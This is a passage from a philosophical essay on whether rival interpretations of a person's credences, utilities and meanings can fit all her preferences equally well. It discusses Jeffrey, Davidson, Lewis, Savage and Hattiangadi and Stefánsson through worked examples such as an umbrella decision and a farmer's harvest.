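Jeffrey's interpreter knows whether the woman at the window prefers taking her umbrella to leaving it, and also whether she would rather it rained. An interpreter who knows only her preferences among acts is left with more rival interpretations.

With slightly different payoffs from before, a walk with the umbrella is worth 6 to her in rain and 7 in dry weather, and a walk without it is worth 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Her credence in rain is 0.8, so taking the umbrella has expected utility 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.2, and leaving it has 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.

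Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contains a recipe for replacing her credence with almost any other. For each kind of weather, divide the old credence by the new one and multiply all the utilities in that weather by the result. To give her credence 0.5 in rain, multiply the utilities in rain by 1.6 and those in dry weather by 0.4. The sums become:

Take the umbrella: 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 6.2

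Leave it behind: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2

She now thinks rain is no more likely than not, but differences between outcomes matter four times as much to her in the rain as in dry weather. The same method works for any other act whose results depend on the weather. Unlike Jeffrey's transformation, it can assign her any credence in rain strictly between 0 and 1.

Jeffrey's interpreter can also ask whether the agent would rather be carrying an umbrella in rain or in dry weather. On the original utilities she prefers dry weather, by 7 to 6, and on the rescaled ones she prefers rain, by 9.6 to 2.8. This preference distinguishes the two interpretations, but because it is about the weather itself, she can't express it by choosing between acts that don't affect the weather.

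Elliott also reconstructs an argument of Lewis's in which the interpreter knows everything a person senses and does, and everything she would have done if she had sensed something else. Three possibilities might differ in nothing she will ever sense or do, such as three ways life might be going for a cousin she will never hear from again. One interpretation gives them credences 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and utilities 3, 6 and 9. Another gives them credences 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and utilities 7, 7 and 5. On both interpretations, the possibilities have a total credence of 0.6 and an average utility, weighted by credence, of 7. Since no experience or act of hers distinguishes between the possibilities, the two interpretations yield the same behaviour now and after anything she might learn. But she thinks the third possibility is the most likely of the three on the first interpretation, and rules it out on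 the second.

Elliott thinks that Lewis's interpreter doesn't know most of the preferences of the person being interpreted. If she ranks four options, her behaviour reveals only which she likes best. To find out how she ranks the middle two, the interpreter would need to know what she would do if she learned that only those two were available, and learned nothing else. But her evidence consists of sights and sounds, which never tell her exactly that and nothing more. An economist would stipulate that her options are limited to those two, but Lewis's data don't include what she would choose under such a stipulation, and Elliott doubts that such choices would reliably reveal her actual preferences.

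### Meaning against utility

The interpreter can also leave the credence and utility of every sentence alone and change what the sentences mean. Here are the umbrella figures again, this time attached to the woman's sentence "Tesk amu" instead of to the weather:

| | "Tesk amu" is true (credence 0.8) | "Tesk amu" is false (credence 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the umbrella | 6 | 7 | 6.2 |
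| Leaves it behind | 0 | 10 | 2 |

If the sentence means that it is raining, the woman expects rain and hates getting soaked. Suppose instead that it means that it is not raining. Then she has credence 0.8 in dry weather, and walking without an umbrella is worth 0 to her in the dry and 10 in the rain. She takes her umbrella because she expects it to be dry and hates being without one in the dry. Reversing the truth conditions swaps both the credences and the payoffs for rain and dry weather, so the expected utilities are still 6.2 with the umbrella and 2 without it.

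More choices of the same kind would not help decide between the interpretations, because the calculation uses only the numbers in the table. An interpreter can pair off the possible states of the world in any way and swap the members of each pair throughout the subject's meanings, beliefs and desires. Every sentence keeps its credence and its utility, and every act keeps its expected utility. In the woman's case, the swap reverses the truth conditions of her sentence, along with what she believes about the weather and what she wants from it, whereas shifting the reference of "Rome" and its predicate left the truth conditions of the whole sentence unchanged.

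Davidson's test for "not both" does not detect the reversal either, because "Tesk amu" is a simple sentence and reversing it does not change the meaning of any connective. But an interpreter who reversed every sentence, including compound ones, would turn "not both" into "neither ... nor", which Rabinowicz's extra requirement excludes.

As with the river reading, though, the interpreter must also reinterpret related sentences or ascribe odd beliefs to the woman, in this case about clouds, puddles and drying laundry. These changes don't make the reversed interpretation inconsistent, but he can no longer present it as a small correction to an otherwise normal account of her.

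The interpretations differ in how her credence in "Tesk amu" varies with the weather. On the reversed reading, she becomes mistakenly confident that it is dry whenever she sees rain. An interpreter can rule this reading out by appealing to charity, but the structure of her preferences does not rule it out.

### Belief against the rule of choice

Both parties have assumed so far that the subject maximises expected utility. The theorems that derive a unique credence function from preferences depend on this assumption. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, only one probability function represents the preferences "under EU-maximization". Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, observes that without this assumption the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

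Zynda's example replaces each credence p with a degree of belief b = 9p + 1, so that the scale runs from 1 to 10. For the woman at the window, 0.8 in rain becomes 8.2 and 0.2 in dry weather becomes 2.8. These add up to 11, although her degree of belief in a certainty is 10. To compensate, the interpreter changes the rule. For each possible outcome of an act, he multiplies its utility by the degree of belief, subtracts the utility once, and then adds up the results:

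Take the umbrella: (8.2 × 6 − 6) + (2.8 × 7 − 7) = 55.8

Leave it behind: (8.2 × 0 − 0) + (2.8 × 10 − 10) = 18

These are nine times the old totals of 6.2 and 2, so the choice is the same, as it would be for any other pair of acts. The new scale needn't be a linear function of the old one. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott replaces each credence with 10 raised to the power of that credence. The matching decision rule raises each new degree of belief to the power of the corresponding utility and multiplies the results. Taking the umbrella then scores 10 to the power 6.2, roughly 1.6 million, and going without it scores 10 squared, or 100.

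All these versions agree about which of two events she thinks more likely, and anyone can convert one into another without losing information. Elliott regards them as different notations for the same psychology, like measuring length on an unusual scale. It is hard to think of evidence about the woman that would favour one version, unless she did sums in her head with particular numbers.

Attitudes to risk produce a more serious disagreement. In rank-dependent utility theory, a person values an act by starting from its worst outcome and adding each successive improvement, multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on her credence that she will do at least that well. Suppose her weight for a credence p is p squared, which makes her cautious, and her utilities are proportional to money. She has credence 0.6 that a ferry will be late. A bet that pays 100 if it is late and nothing otherwise is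 worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36 to her. Someone with a credence of 0.36 who did no weighting would pay the same for the bet.

A bet that pays 100 if the ferry is not late provides a test. Her credence that it will not be late is 0.4, so the bet is worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16 to her. If 0.36 were her probability that the ferry will be late, her probability that it will not be late would be 0.64, and the bet would be worth 64. Her prices for the two bets therefore rule out the interpretation on which she has ordinary probabilities and no special attitude to risk.

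But they do not rule out degrees of belief of 0.36 and 0.16, which do not add up to 1. Mathematicians call a belief function that allows this a non-additive capacity. The rule uses her credences only after squaring them, so if the rival interpreter squares all her other credences too and drops the weighting, the two interpretations agree about every bet, however many outcomes it has. The disagreement also affects the truth theory, because the interpretations can differ over which sentences she holds true. If the threshold for holding a sentence true is 0.5, she holds "The ferry will be late" true if her credence is 0.6, but holds neither it nor its negation true if her degrees of belief are 0.36 and 0.16.

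Requiring degrees of belief to be probabilities does not always rule out the rivals. If the woman at the window has preferences only about acts whose results depend on rain, an interpreter can give her credence 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in dry weather, with a weighting that turns 0.7 into 0.8 and 0.3 into 0.2. Taking the umbrella is then worth 6, the value of its worst outcome, plus 0.2 × 1 for the improvement in dry weather. Leaving it is worth 0.2 × 10, so the totals are again 6.2 and 2. This rival fails once she also has preferences about bets on a fine enough range of other events. The weighting never changes which of two events she thinks more likely, and the argument about hundredths shows that two probability functions that agree on every such comparison must be identical.

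In the ferry case, the interpreter could look at how she bets on a coin that she has seen land heads about half the time. If she would pay only 25 for a bet that pays 100 on heads, and the same for one on tails, she is probably discounting risky prospects in general. If she would pay 50 for either, the squared weighting is wrong, and the low prices of 36 and 16 probably reflect her opinion of the ferry. Both inferences assume that her credence in heads is one half. The interpreter bases that assumption on what she has seen of the coin, because prices of 25 would also fit someone who did no weighting and had a credence of 0.25 in each outcome.

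## Whether equal fit means there is no fact about what someone believes

Two interpreters can agree about every choice the farmer will make and still disagree about whether she thinks a poor harvest more likely than an excellent one. One response is that neither interpreter is right, because there is no fact about which she thinks more likely. The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

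1. Rival interpretations fit all of a person's behaviour equally well.
2. Nothing beyond behaviour and the principles of interpretation fixes what the person believes, wants and means.
3. The rivals ascribe different beliefs, desires or meanings to the person, rather than the same ones in a different notation.

Therefore, wherever the rivals differ, there is no fact about what the person believes, wants or means.

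Equal fit does not establish this without premise 2. Two hypotheses about a dinosaur's colour may fit every surviving fossil equally well, but the dinosaur still had a colour. If premise 2 is true, belief is different, because nothing further about the farmer could make one interpretation right. The equal fit in premise 1 must also include fit with the principles of interpretation. If one interpretation fits every act but makes the farmer wildly irrational, the principle of charity gives a reason to reject it.

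Quine accepts the whole argument, at least for translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a question has no answer if the physical facts don't settle it, and that the only physical facts relevant to translation concern observable behaviour. Davidson agrees that rival interpretations will remain but rejects premise 3. Lewis rejects premise 1 because he expects the full set of principles to leave no serious rivals. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reject premise 2 because they think there can be a fact about what a person believes even when rival interpretations fit equally well.

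### Davidson's comparison with temperature

In *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, Davidson points out that nobody doubts the reality of weight because we can record it in either pounds or kilograms. If one box weighs twice as much as another, it does so in both units. He makes the same point about temperature in *Three Varieties of Knowledge*, and adds, "The invariant is the fact of the matter." An interpreter uses their own sentences as the scale for someone's beliefs, and more than one way of assigning sentences to those beliefs may work equally well. So Davidson thinks rival interpretations are no more incompatible than a weight in pounds and the same weight in kilograms.

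This works well for the two ways of assigning a reference to "Rome", which give every sentence equivalent truth conditions. It is less convincing for credences. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 25 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 77 degrees Fahrenheit. Both scales put the temperatures in the same order and make the first gap twice the second. The second number is twice the first only in Celsius, but that difference only reflects where each scale has its zero.

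The Jeffrey transformation can change whether the farmer thinks a poor harvest or an excellent one is more likely, whereas converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two days is warmer.

Davidson could accept this without contradicting himself. Under his principle, we look for whatever stays the same across acceptable interpretations, and the order of credences differs between them. "She thinks a poor harvest more likely than an excellent one" would then be like "Today is twice as warm as yesterday", which is true or false only relative to a scale. A formula converts one interpretation into the other, as one does for temperature scales.

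But people choose temperature scales by convention, and could have agreed to call the freezing point of water 50 degrees. If the choice of c were a convention too, an interpreter could stipulate that the farmer's credence in a good or excellent harvest is 0.2, or that it is 0.8, since both are within the permitted range. It is very hard to believe that an interpreter could settle by stipulation whether she expects a decent harvest.

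Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report that Ian Hacking in 1975 and William Child in 1994 questioned whether the indeterminacy in Davidson's theory is as superficial as he suggests. Hacking's criticism came before Davidson extended the theory to desire, so it cannot depend on the Jeffrey transformation. Davidson also accepts cases, such as the speaker who calls emeralds blue, where rival interpretations differ on whether a sentence is true. That example is milder than the farmer's, because it is easy to believe there is no sharp line between an odd opinion about colour and an odd use of a colour word.

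The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that Davidson made beliefs too real. He thought that two systems for ascribing beliefs to someone could differ substantially, and even predict different behaviour, with nothing to show which gave the person's real beliefs. Davidson replied that an ascription of beliefs predicts nothing without a psychological theory, so different predictions don't show that the ascriptions are incompatible, and he asked what else could. One answer is that the ascriptions can contradict each other, as they do in the farmer's case. Both of her interpreters use Jeffrey's theory and predict the same choices, but one says she thinks a poor harvest more likely than an excellent one, and the other denies it.

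"Varu denta" raises a similar problem for meaning. Davidson has to treat "Red won" and "Blue won" as equally good translations, although any interpreter knows that they can't both be true. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, discusses a general objection of this kind by Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who argue that indeterminacy forces interpreters to treat sentences of their own language as equivalent when they know they aren't. Pounds and kilograms don't raise this problem, because "It weighs 2.2 pounds" and "It weighs 1 kilogram" are true of almost exactly the same things.

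### What would be left of belief

A defender of Davidson can reply that only what all the acceptable interpretations share is real. Lewis (1983) considers this option in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* for the case where several interpretations of Karl tie for best. We could ascribe to Karl only the attitudes on which they all agree or, "more daringly", every attitude that any of them gives him, as we might count everything stated in an inconsistent novel as true in the story.

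Restricting the farmer's beliefs to what all the interpretations share has a strange result. With c anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, only two of the six pairwise comparisons between the four harvests come out the same way on every interpretation. She thinks a good harvest more likely than an excellent one, and a poor harvest more likely than a failure. There would be no fact about whether she thinks a good harvest more likely than a poor one. She would have a credence of exactly 0.4 that the harvest will be either excellent or a failure, because the two extremes cancel out and their disjunction has desirability 0, but there would be no fact about which of the two she thinks more likely.

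Some people have no opinion about which of two events is more likely, usually because they have little evidence. But the gaps in the farmer's opinions would remain even if she had forty years of careful records. They could also disappear for irrelevant reasons. If she had a tiny credence in an asteroid strike with utility −20, this would limit c so much that, on every remaining interpretation, she thinks a poor harvest more likely than an excellent one. Davidson believes that the content of any attitude depends on many others, so he might accept that worrying about asteroids could give her a definite opinion about the harvest, but this kind of dependence is implausible.

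Both interpretations of the woman who says "Varu denta" give her a credence of 0.6 that Red won, but they give her different desires. On one she supports Blue, and on the other she supports Red. If we count only what the interpretations share, she has that credence, but there is no fact about which team she supports. On Lewis's more daring option, she supports both.

The defender can point out that her preferences are the same under every interpretation, as is the product of credence and utility for each sentence, so what the interpretations share is enough to predict her choices. That is correct, but it comes close to abandoning the idea that belief is separate from preference. We ordinarily distinguish a farmer who bought insurance because she expected a bad harvest from one who bought it because she dreaded a bad harvest, though she thought it unlikely. Davidson set out to discover what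 belief and desire each contributed to a choice, and in many cases what the interpretations share does not determine this.

The farmer may have no doubt about which harvest she thinks is more likely. Lepore and Ludwig argue that people know their own minds without studying their own behaviour, so an interpreter must allow that one of two tied interpretations could be right and the other wrong. Gross replies that this begs the question. The farmer may know what she believes without needing evidence, but it doesn't follow that she knows anything that the complete evidence would leave open. This reply shows that self-knowledge is compatible with Davidson's position, but it is still as hard to accept that the farmer's confident answer to "Which do you think is more likely?" corresponds to no fact about her.

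### Lewis on severe indeterminacy

Lewis accepts that some indeterminacy is unavoidable. Individual words can have unsettled meanings, and there is also what he calls indeterminacy of compromise, where no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly and the principles can reasonably be balanced in several ways. His example is a compulsive thief with confused desires. An interpretation that makes the thief's conduct more rational might make his desires harder to understand, and there may be no single best balance.

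Lewis refuses to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still differ over beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of sentences. He says that if you prove the known constraints allow this, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints." He finds it far more credible that he has misconceived the whole problem than that interpretation is severely indeterminate.

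Whenever somebody produces a tie, Lewis can say that a constraint is missing, which can look like a refusal to let anything count against his theory. But he isn't free to invent a constraint. He thinks ordinary people's shared assumptions about belief and desire define those concepts, so a missing constraint would have to be something that everyone already takes for granted and that philosophers have failed to write down. If he appealed to an esoteric discovery about the brain, he would be changing the subject by his own standards.

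The farmer's two sets of figures also aren't yet a counterexample. If the revised figures don't match the harvests she has seen, they violate Lewis's version of charity, even though they fit all her preferences. To refute Lewis, a critic would have to show that both sets satisfy all his principles. He denies that even this would establish indeterminacy, but he seems too confident. If philosophers searched long enough for the missing platitude and didn't find it, it would become reasonable to think that common sense doesn't settle the matter.

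Lewis's postscript gives an example of how the constraints can change. In 1974 he tried to interpret Karl in isolation. By 1983 he thought that Karl's beliefs depend on the best interpretation of his kind, which is normally humans in general. Lewis compares Karl with a defective pocket calculator. A hardware state counts as storing a particular number because it plays that role in other calculators of the same model, even if it doesn't in this one. Lewis made the change to allow for unusual individuals, but it could also rule out an interpretation that fits the farmer and almost nobody else. He points out that it could add indeterminacy too, because it may be unclear which group counts as someone's kind.

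### Ties as an objection to interpretationism

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson instead start by assuming that there is a fact about what a person believes, except where the person's own attitudes are vague, as many people's beliefs about heaps and clouds are. If different interpretations fit equally well where a person has a definite belief, then behaviour and the principles of interpretation do not determine that belief. They conclude that interpretationism, at least in the form that relies on existing decision theories, fails as an account of belief.

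They argue against interpretationists who want to defend physicalism about the mind, the view that the physical facts fix all the mental facts. These interpretationists claim that an ideal interpreter who knew all the physical facts about Karla, the woman in the snow example, could deduce what she believes. This defence works only if the interpreter can rule out every possible world physically identical to ours in which Karla believes something else. Suppose she thinks snow is more likely in Copenhagen than in London. If an interpretation with the opposite order fits just as well, the interpreter cannot rule out a physically identical world in which she thinks snow is more likely in London.

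This is a good objection to an interpretationist who agrees that Karla has a definite opinion. It gives Davidson less reason to change his mind, because he can deny that there is a fact about the order. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't argue that there is one, but assume realism about belief and set other views aside. Their assumption is very plausible for ordinary opinions about snow or harvests, but the indeterminacy argument challenges it.

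A tie also doesn't show that physicalism is false. Lewis notes that two physically identical Karls could both have indeterminate attitudes. As long as the same interpretations were acceptable for both, there would be no mental difference between them. And if Karla's opinion is definite, the physical facts might fix it in a way that doesn't depend on interpretation, perhaps through causal connections between her brain states and the things they represent. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson criticise one argument for physicalism and leave these possibilities open.

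### What the interpreter is for

Lewis's all-knowing interpreter is only a dramatic device, so the physical facts would determine Karl's beliefs even if nobody ever tried to interpret him. Davidson gives the interpreter a larger role. On Kathrin Glüer's reading of him, reported in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, people communicate meanings, so the evidence that determines those meanings must be available to an ordinary person.

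The difference affects premise 2. If only evidence available to an ordinary observer can fix what the farmer believes, then facts about the inside of her brain can't break a tie. Lewis's interpreter could use those facts. Timothy Williamson has accused Davidson of verificationism, because Davidson seems to hold that nobody can have a belief unless we could have evidence of it. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* also rejects the restriction to ordinary evidence. Humans can't see ultraviolet light, but an interpreter who knows some optics can take a bee to be perceiving ultraviolet colours. If interpreters can use background knowledge of this kind, there seems to be no principled reason to exclude any other physical fact.

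Davidson has a separate reason for involving other people. Cows typically cause a child's thoughts about cows, but so do patterns of light on the retina and events that happened before there were any cows. Davidson holds that the thoughts are about cows, rather than these other causes, because the child and a teacher respond to the same animals and to each other's responses, and the cause they share gives the child's thoughts their content. If he is right, other people help to determine what someone thinks about, but through a history of interaction. It doesn't follow that a stranger who interprets the farmer years later can make one account of her beliefs correct by choosing it. Even if her upbringing determined that her word for harvests is about harvests, it would not determine how likely she thinks a poor harvest is.

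Some philosophers let what a person believes depend partly on interpreters' standards. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that people ascribe beliefs by many standards, and that philosophers who explain belief by interpretation should accept that what someone believes can be indeterminate between interpreters. Robert Williams objects that making the facts about belief depend on an interpreter's projects and opinions would be circular, because each person's beliefs would hold only relative to someone else's perspective, which would itself consist partly of beliefs.

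*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* takes a middle position, based on a suggestion by John Hawthorne. Anyone who is interested in whether it will rain is also interested in whether it is true that it will rain. All interpreters therefore share an interest in truth, which makes it appropriate for them to describe beliefs by their truth conditions. Their more particular interests don't justify an interpretation in this way. To interpret a lion correctly, we would have to attend to what matters to lions, even if it doesn't matter to us. Similarly, a grain merchant and an insurer might find different values of c convenient for dealing with the farmer, but that would give neither a reason to think their value was the right one.

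## Whether a stronger decision theory removes the rivals

The argument for indeterminacy needs rival interpretations that fit everything a person does. Jeffrey's theory allows such rivals because a person's preferences do not fix the number c. In other decision theories, there are theorems showing that a person's preferences fix her probabilities and utilities, except for the zero and unit of utility. Philosophers since Ramsey have often taken these theorems to show that a rational person's choices determine what she believes. If they are right, the farmer's two interpreters disagree only because they are using a weak theory.

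Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem will settle the disagreement, because each one leaves beliefs underdetermined, applies to no actual person, or needs information that an interpreter can't get from the physical facts. They call this a trilemma. It rests on a survey of existing theories, so it holds only if the objection to each theory does.

### What the theorems prove

A representation theorem shows that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, some credences and utilities fit them. A typical theorem also has a uniqueness clause, under which no other credences fit and any other utilities that fit differ only in their zero and unit. Some of the conditions require her preferences to be consistent. For instance, if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, she must prefer tea to milk. Other conditions require her to have preferences about a very wide range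 of things.

If the preferences of the woman at the window meet Savage's conditions, his theorem gives her a unique credence in rain, but only on the assumption that a prize has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, Bradley (2015) shows in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, anyone who meets the conditions also fits an interpretation with equal credence in every state and utilities that vary from state to state, like the one that changed her credence from 0.8 to 0.5. Savage's conditions on preference require only that she rank prizes in the same order in every state, so the uniqueness of her credence depends on a further assumption about what she wants.

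### Extreme hopes and fears

In a footnote, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention that Jeffrey's own theory can give a unique ranking of propositions by likelihood if the person's preferences are unbounded. By this they mean that for anything she considers, there is something she would prefer. This condition is too weak. There might always be something she would prefer even though her utilities never pass a limit, as with prospects worth 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which never reach 2. The condition also doesn't cover losses.

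Schwarz's *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* gives nearly the same formula for the rivals as the one used here, in which an interpreter multiplies each credence by 1 plus c times the utility. This multiplier can't be negative. If there is no limit to how good things could be, c must be at least 0, because with a negative c a good enough outcome would make the multiplier negative. But c can be positive if there is a limit to how bad things could be. If the farmer thinks no possible outcome has a utility below −2 but sees no limit to her possible windfalls, her credence in a good or excellent harvest can be anything from about 0.5 to about 0.85. Her utilities must be unbounded both above and below to force c to be 0.

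Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have unbounded utilities, and find it implausible that anyone would need them to have beliefs. They also mention the St Petersburg paradox, in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and offers a prize that doubles in value with each toss, so the game has infinite expected utility. The paradox is a weaker objection to Jeffrey's theory than to most others. Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that Jeffrey's theory doesn't require anyone to evaluate gambles with arbitrary probabilities, because each prospect keeps the probability the person actually gives it. The farmer can have unbounded utilities if her credences shrink fast enough as the stakes grow, and if she gives no credence to being offered the casino's game.

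Very large utilities would do almost as well as unbounded ones. Suppose the farmer's harvests still have utilities from −2 to 2, but she also gives a tiny credence to one outcome worth 1,000 and to another worth −1,000. Then c must lie between −0.001 and 0.001, and her credence in a good or excellent harvest must lie between about 0.4993 and 0.5007. If the man who wanted peace and a quarter also gave a tiny credence to something worth 1,000, an interpreter could raise his credence in nuclear war only to about 0.002, instead of 0.4.

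So an interpreter doesn't need unbounded utilities if the subject has extreme enough hopes and fears. But the credences in the extreme outcomes remain unsettled, since an interpreter could double the farmer's credence in her enormous windfall or reduce it to almost nothing. And, as with the asteroid, it is hard to believe that imagining a windfall could give her a definite opinion about the harvest.

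### Prizes that are worth the same in every state

Savage uses bets to find out which of two events a person thinks more likely. Suppose the farmer would rather receive a given prize if the harvest is poor than if it is excellent. If the prize is worth the same to her in either case, she must think a poor harvest more likely. This would rule out setting c to 0.2, which makes her think an excellent harvest more likely. But money is probably worth more to her in a poor year. Bradley's own example is a person who prefers £100 to a case of wine, but would rather have the wine if inflation is high.

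One remedy is to describe each outcome so fully that the state can't affect its value. "£1,000" might become "£1,000 and a full barn". However, Savage also requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. With four possible harvests and ten outcomes, there are 10,000 of these assignments, which he calls acts. They include constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. One constant act would give the farmer £1,000 and a full barn even in a year when her crop has failed.

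The economist Robert Aumann objected to such acts in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied, Bradley reports, that outcomes are ultimately experiences, and that impossible acts are useful in the way construction lines are in geometry. Neither point persuades Bradley. Even the value of an experience depends on the state of the world, since someone who generally prefers amusement to sadness would not prefer it when a close friend has died. The comparison with geometry doesn't help an interpreter, who has to discover the farmer's preferences and can't add them wherever they are needed, as a geometer adds construction lines. The farmer may have no preference about an act that she thinks impossible.

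Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough, provided that one is better than the other. Elliott points out that constant acts may be ordinary for someone who cares about very little. If a gambler cares only about winning and losing, one act may well guarantee a win and another a loss. Most people care about much more. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine that Karla gives some credence to a meteorite strike that will soon kill everyone. A theory that needs only two constant acts still needs an act that would give her the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, objects similarly to theories that need an act capable of making up for any disaster. He invites readers to think of one, but adds, "don't try too hard because there is none."

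An interpreter might leave meteorites aside and use small prizes. If a bar of chocolate is worth exactly as much to the farmer after a poor harvest as after an excellent one, the interpreter could learn a good deal about her credences from a few bets for chocolate. This seems sensible, but the interpreter must already know that she values the chocolate equally in both cases, because the bets can't show it.

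### Adding beliefs or conditionals

Joyce's own theorem starts with two rankings of propositions, one by how much the person wants them to be true and one by how likely she thinks they are. If the rankings meet his conditions, they determine a unique credence function. He does not try to derive the likelihood ranking from the preference ranking. In his view, theorists who try to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire make excessive demands on preferences.

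Only c is missing in the farmer's case, so one judgement about likelihood would be enough. If she thinks an excellent harvest exactly as likely as a failed one, then:

0.2 × (1 + 2c) = 0.2 × (1 − 2c)

This makes c equal to 0. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter can't learn about such judgements of likelihood from raw behaviour, at least if behaviour reveals only preferences. The objection is decisive against deriving beliefs from preferences alone, because a judgement of likelihood is already a belief. But Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts, and needs only one suitable judgement, not the whole ranking. Joyce's theorem doesn't show how to discover one, but that leaves open whether something else could.

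In 1998 Bradley obtained unique credences by adding preferences between conditionals to Jeffrey's theory. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. A simple calculation suggests why such preferences help. Suppose the farmer learns that the bank will cancel a debt if the harvest is poor, and her credence in a poor harvest stays the same. The value of the news is then that credence multiplied by how much better a poor harvest would be with the debt cancelled.

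Say that cancelling the debt would raise the utility of a poor harvest from −1 to 0, and that a bonus from the mill would raise the utility of an excellent harvest from 2 to 4. On her original figures, the two pieces of news are worth:

Debt cancelled if the harvest is poor: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

Bonus paid if the harvest is excellent: 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

If c is 0.2, a poor harvest improves from −1.25 to 0 and an excellent one from 1.43 to 2.22:

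Debt cancelled if the harvest is poor: 0.24 × 1.25 = 0.3

Bonus paid if the harvest is excellent: 0.28 × 0.79 = 0.22

The original interpretation implies that she would rather hear about the bonus, and the revised one implies that she would rather hear about the debt. Her preference between the two conditionals would therefore show which interpretation is wrong.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say that no choice could reveal such a preference, since a guest offered chicken with white wine or beef with beer can choose a meal without showing which conditional she prefers. That claim seems too strong. The farmer could choose between an agreement that cancels her debt in a poor year and one that pays her a bonus in an excellent year, and she would then be choosing which conditional to make true. But the interpreter would have to know what she thought each agreement promised, and Davidson made the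 same objection to Ramsey's gambles.

Davidson's test for "not both" can't provide this knowledge, because it identifies only truth-functional connectives and Bradley's "if" is not one of them. The interpreter could assume that "if A, then B" means "not both A and not B", but the sentence would then express an ordinary proposition in Jeffrey's theory, and preferences about it would again fit both interpretations of the farmer.

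### How close a fit is close enough

Real people also violate the consistency conditions. Maurice Allais devised a problem in which people first choose between a certain million dollars and a ticket from a lottery of 100, where one ticket pays nothing, nine pay five million and ninety pay one million. Allais expected many people to take the certain million. They then choose between a 10 percent chance of one million and a 9 percent chance of five million, and he expected many of the same people to take the chance of five million. Experiments have confirmed this. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires the utility of five million to be less than 10/9 of the utility of one million, and the second requires it to be more.

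Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give a more familiar example. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. A theorist can explain this by saying these people enjoy a bargain. But if utility includes every impulse and bias that affects a choice, the claim that people maximise utility becomes trivial.

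Elliott, who broadly accepts Lewis's approach, holds that the theory of belief and desire need only be roughly true of a typical person. This is a reasonable answer to Allais, because someone who makes a few inconsistent choices may have preferences very close to a consistent set, and the interpreter can treat the exceptions as lapses. Meacham and Weisberg doubt that expected utility theory is the best rough description, because other theories, including rank-dependent utility theory, predict people's choices better. The choice of theory also affects which beliefs an interpreter ascribes, as it did for the bets on the late ferry.

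Rough fit doesn't help with Savage's constant acts. A farmer who has no preference about having a full barn in a year of crop failure isn't close to having the preference that Savage's theorem needs. An interpreter could supply the missing preferences in several ways, which would lead to different credences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson therefore seem right that Savage's theory doesn't apply to actual people. Their objection to unbounded utilities is less convincing, because very large utilities would determine most of a person's credences almost exactly.

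They expect any future theory to face the same trilemma. They argue that conditions weak enough for everyone with beliefs to meet will determine only the products of credence and utility. They don't prove this, but every method considered here confirms it, apart from the case of extreme utilities. Each separates credence from utility only by using some further fact about the person's mind, such as how much she values a prize in different states or which events she thinks equally likely.

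### What a person is choosing between

So far we have assumed that the interpreter knows the subject's preferences. Elliott thinks the theorems assume too much here, because they treat choices as if an observer could identify them without knowing what the subject believes.

An observer who sees what someone does may not know what she was choosing between. In an example from Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* (2020), someone finds a blueberry bush but suspects that the berries might be poisonous tutsan berries. Suppose she walks on. If the observer thinks she rejected a blueberry, he may conclude that she dislikes blueberries, when in fact she rejected a berry that, for all she knew, might have been poisonous. To describe her options correctly, he has to leave out the fact that the berry is a blueberry, and he can't know to do this unless he knows that she is unsure what it is.

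An interpreter who uses the theorems also needs to know how a person ranks options that the person would never take. Elliott doubts that we could learn this from what she would choose if only two such options were available. If her beliefs stayed the same, she would still think her favourite option was available, and nothing would explain why she didn't take it. If her beliefs changed, she would now think that nearly everything she had thought she could do was impossible, and this would probably change many of her other beliefs and preferences too.

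Elliott accepts that small restrictions are less of a problem. If a café runs out of tea, we can learn something about whether a customer prefers coffee or milk. But Savage's theorem requires preferences over a vast range of acts, and few of the restrictions needed to reveal them would be small. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson allow that an interpreter might be able to determine preferences from raw behaviour, but if Elliott is right, the interpreter usually can't, and a better theorem would not help.

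### Whether the credences are really hers

Even if an interpreter knew all the farmer's preferences and had a theorem that yielded a single credence function, he would still need a reason to think that these were her credences. This matters to anyone who wants to know what the farmer believes, though it may not matter to an economist who treats credences only as a way of representing preferences. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha 2015) contrasts the economist's view with the view that credences are psychologically real.

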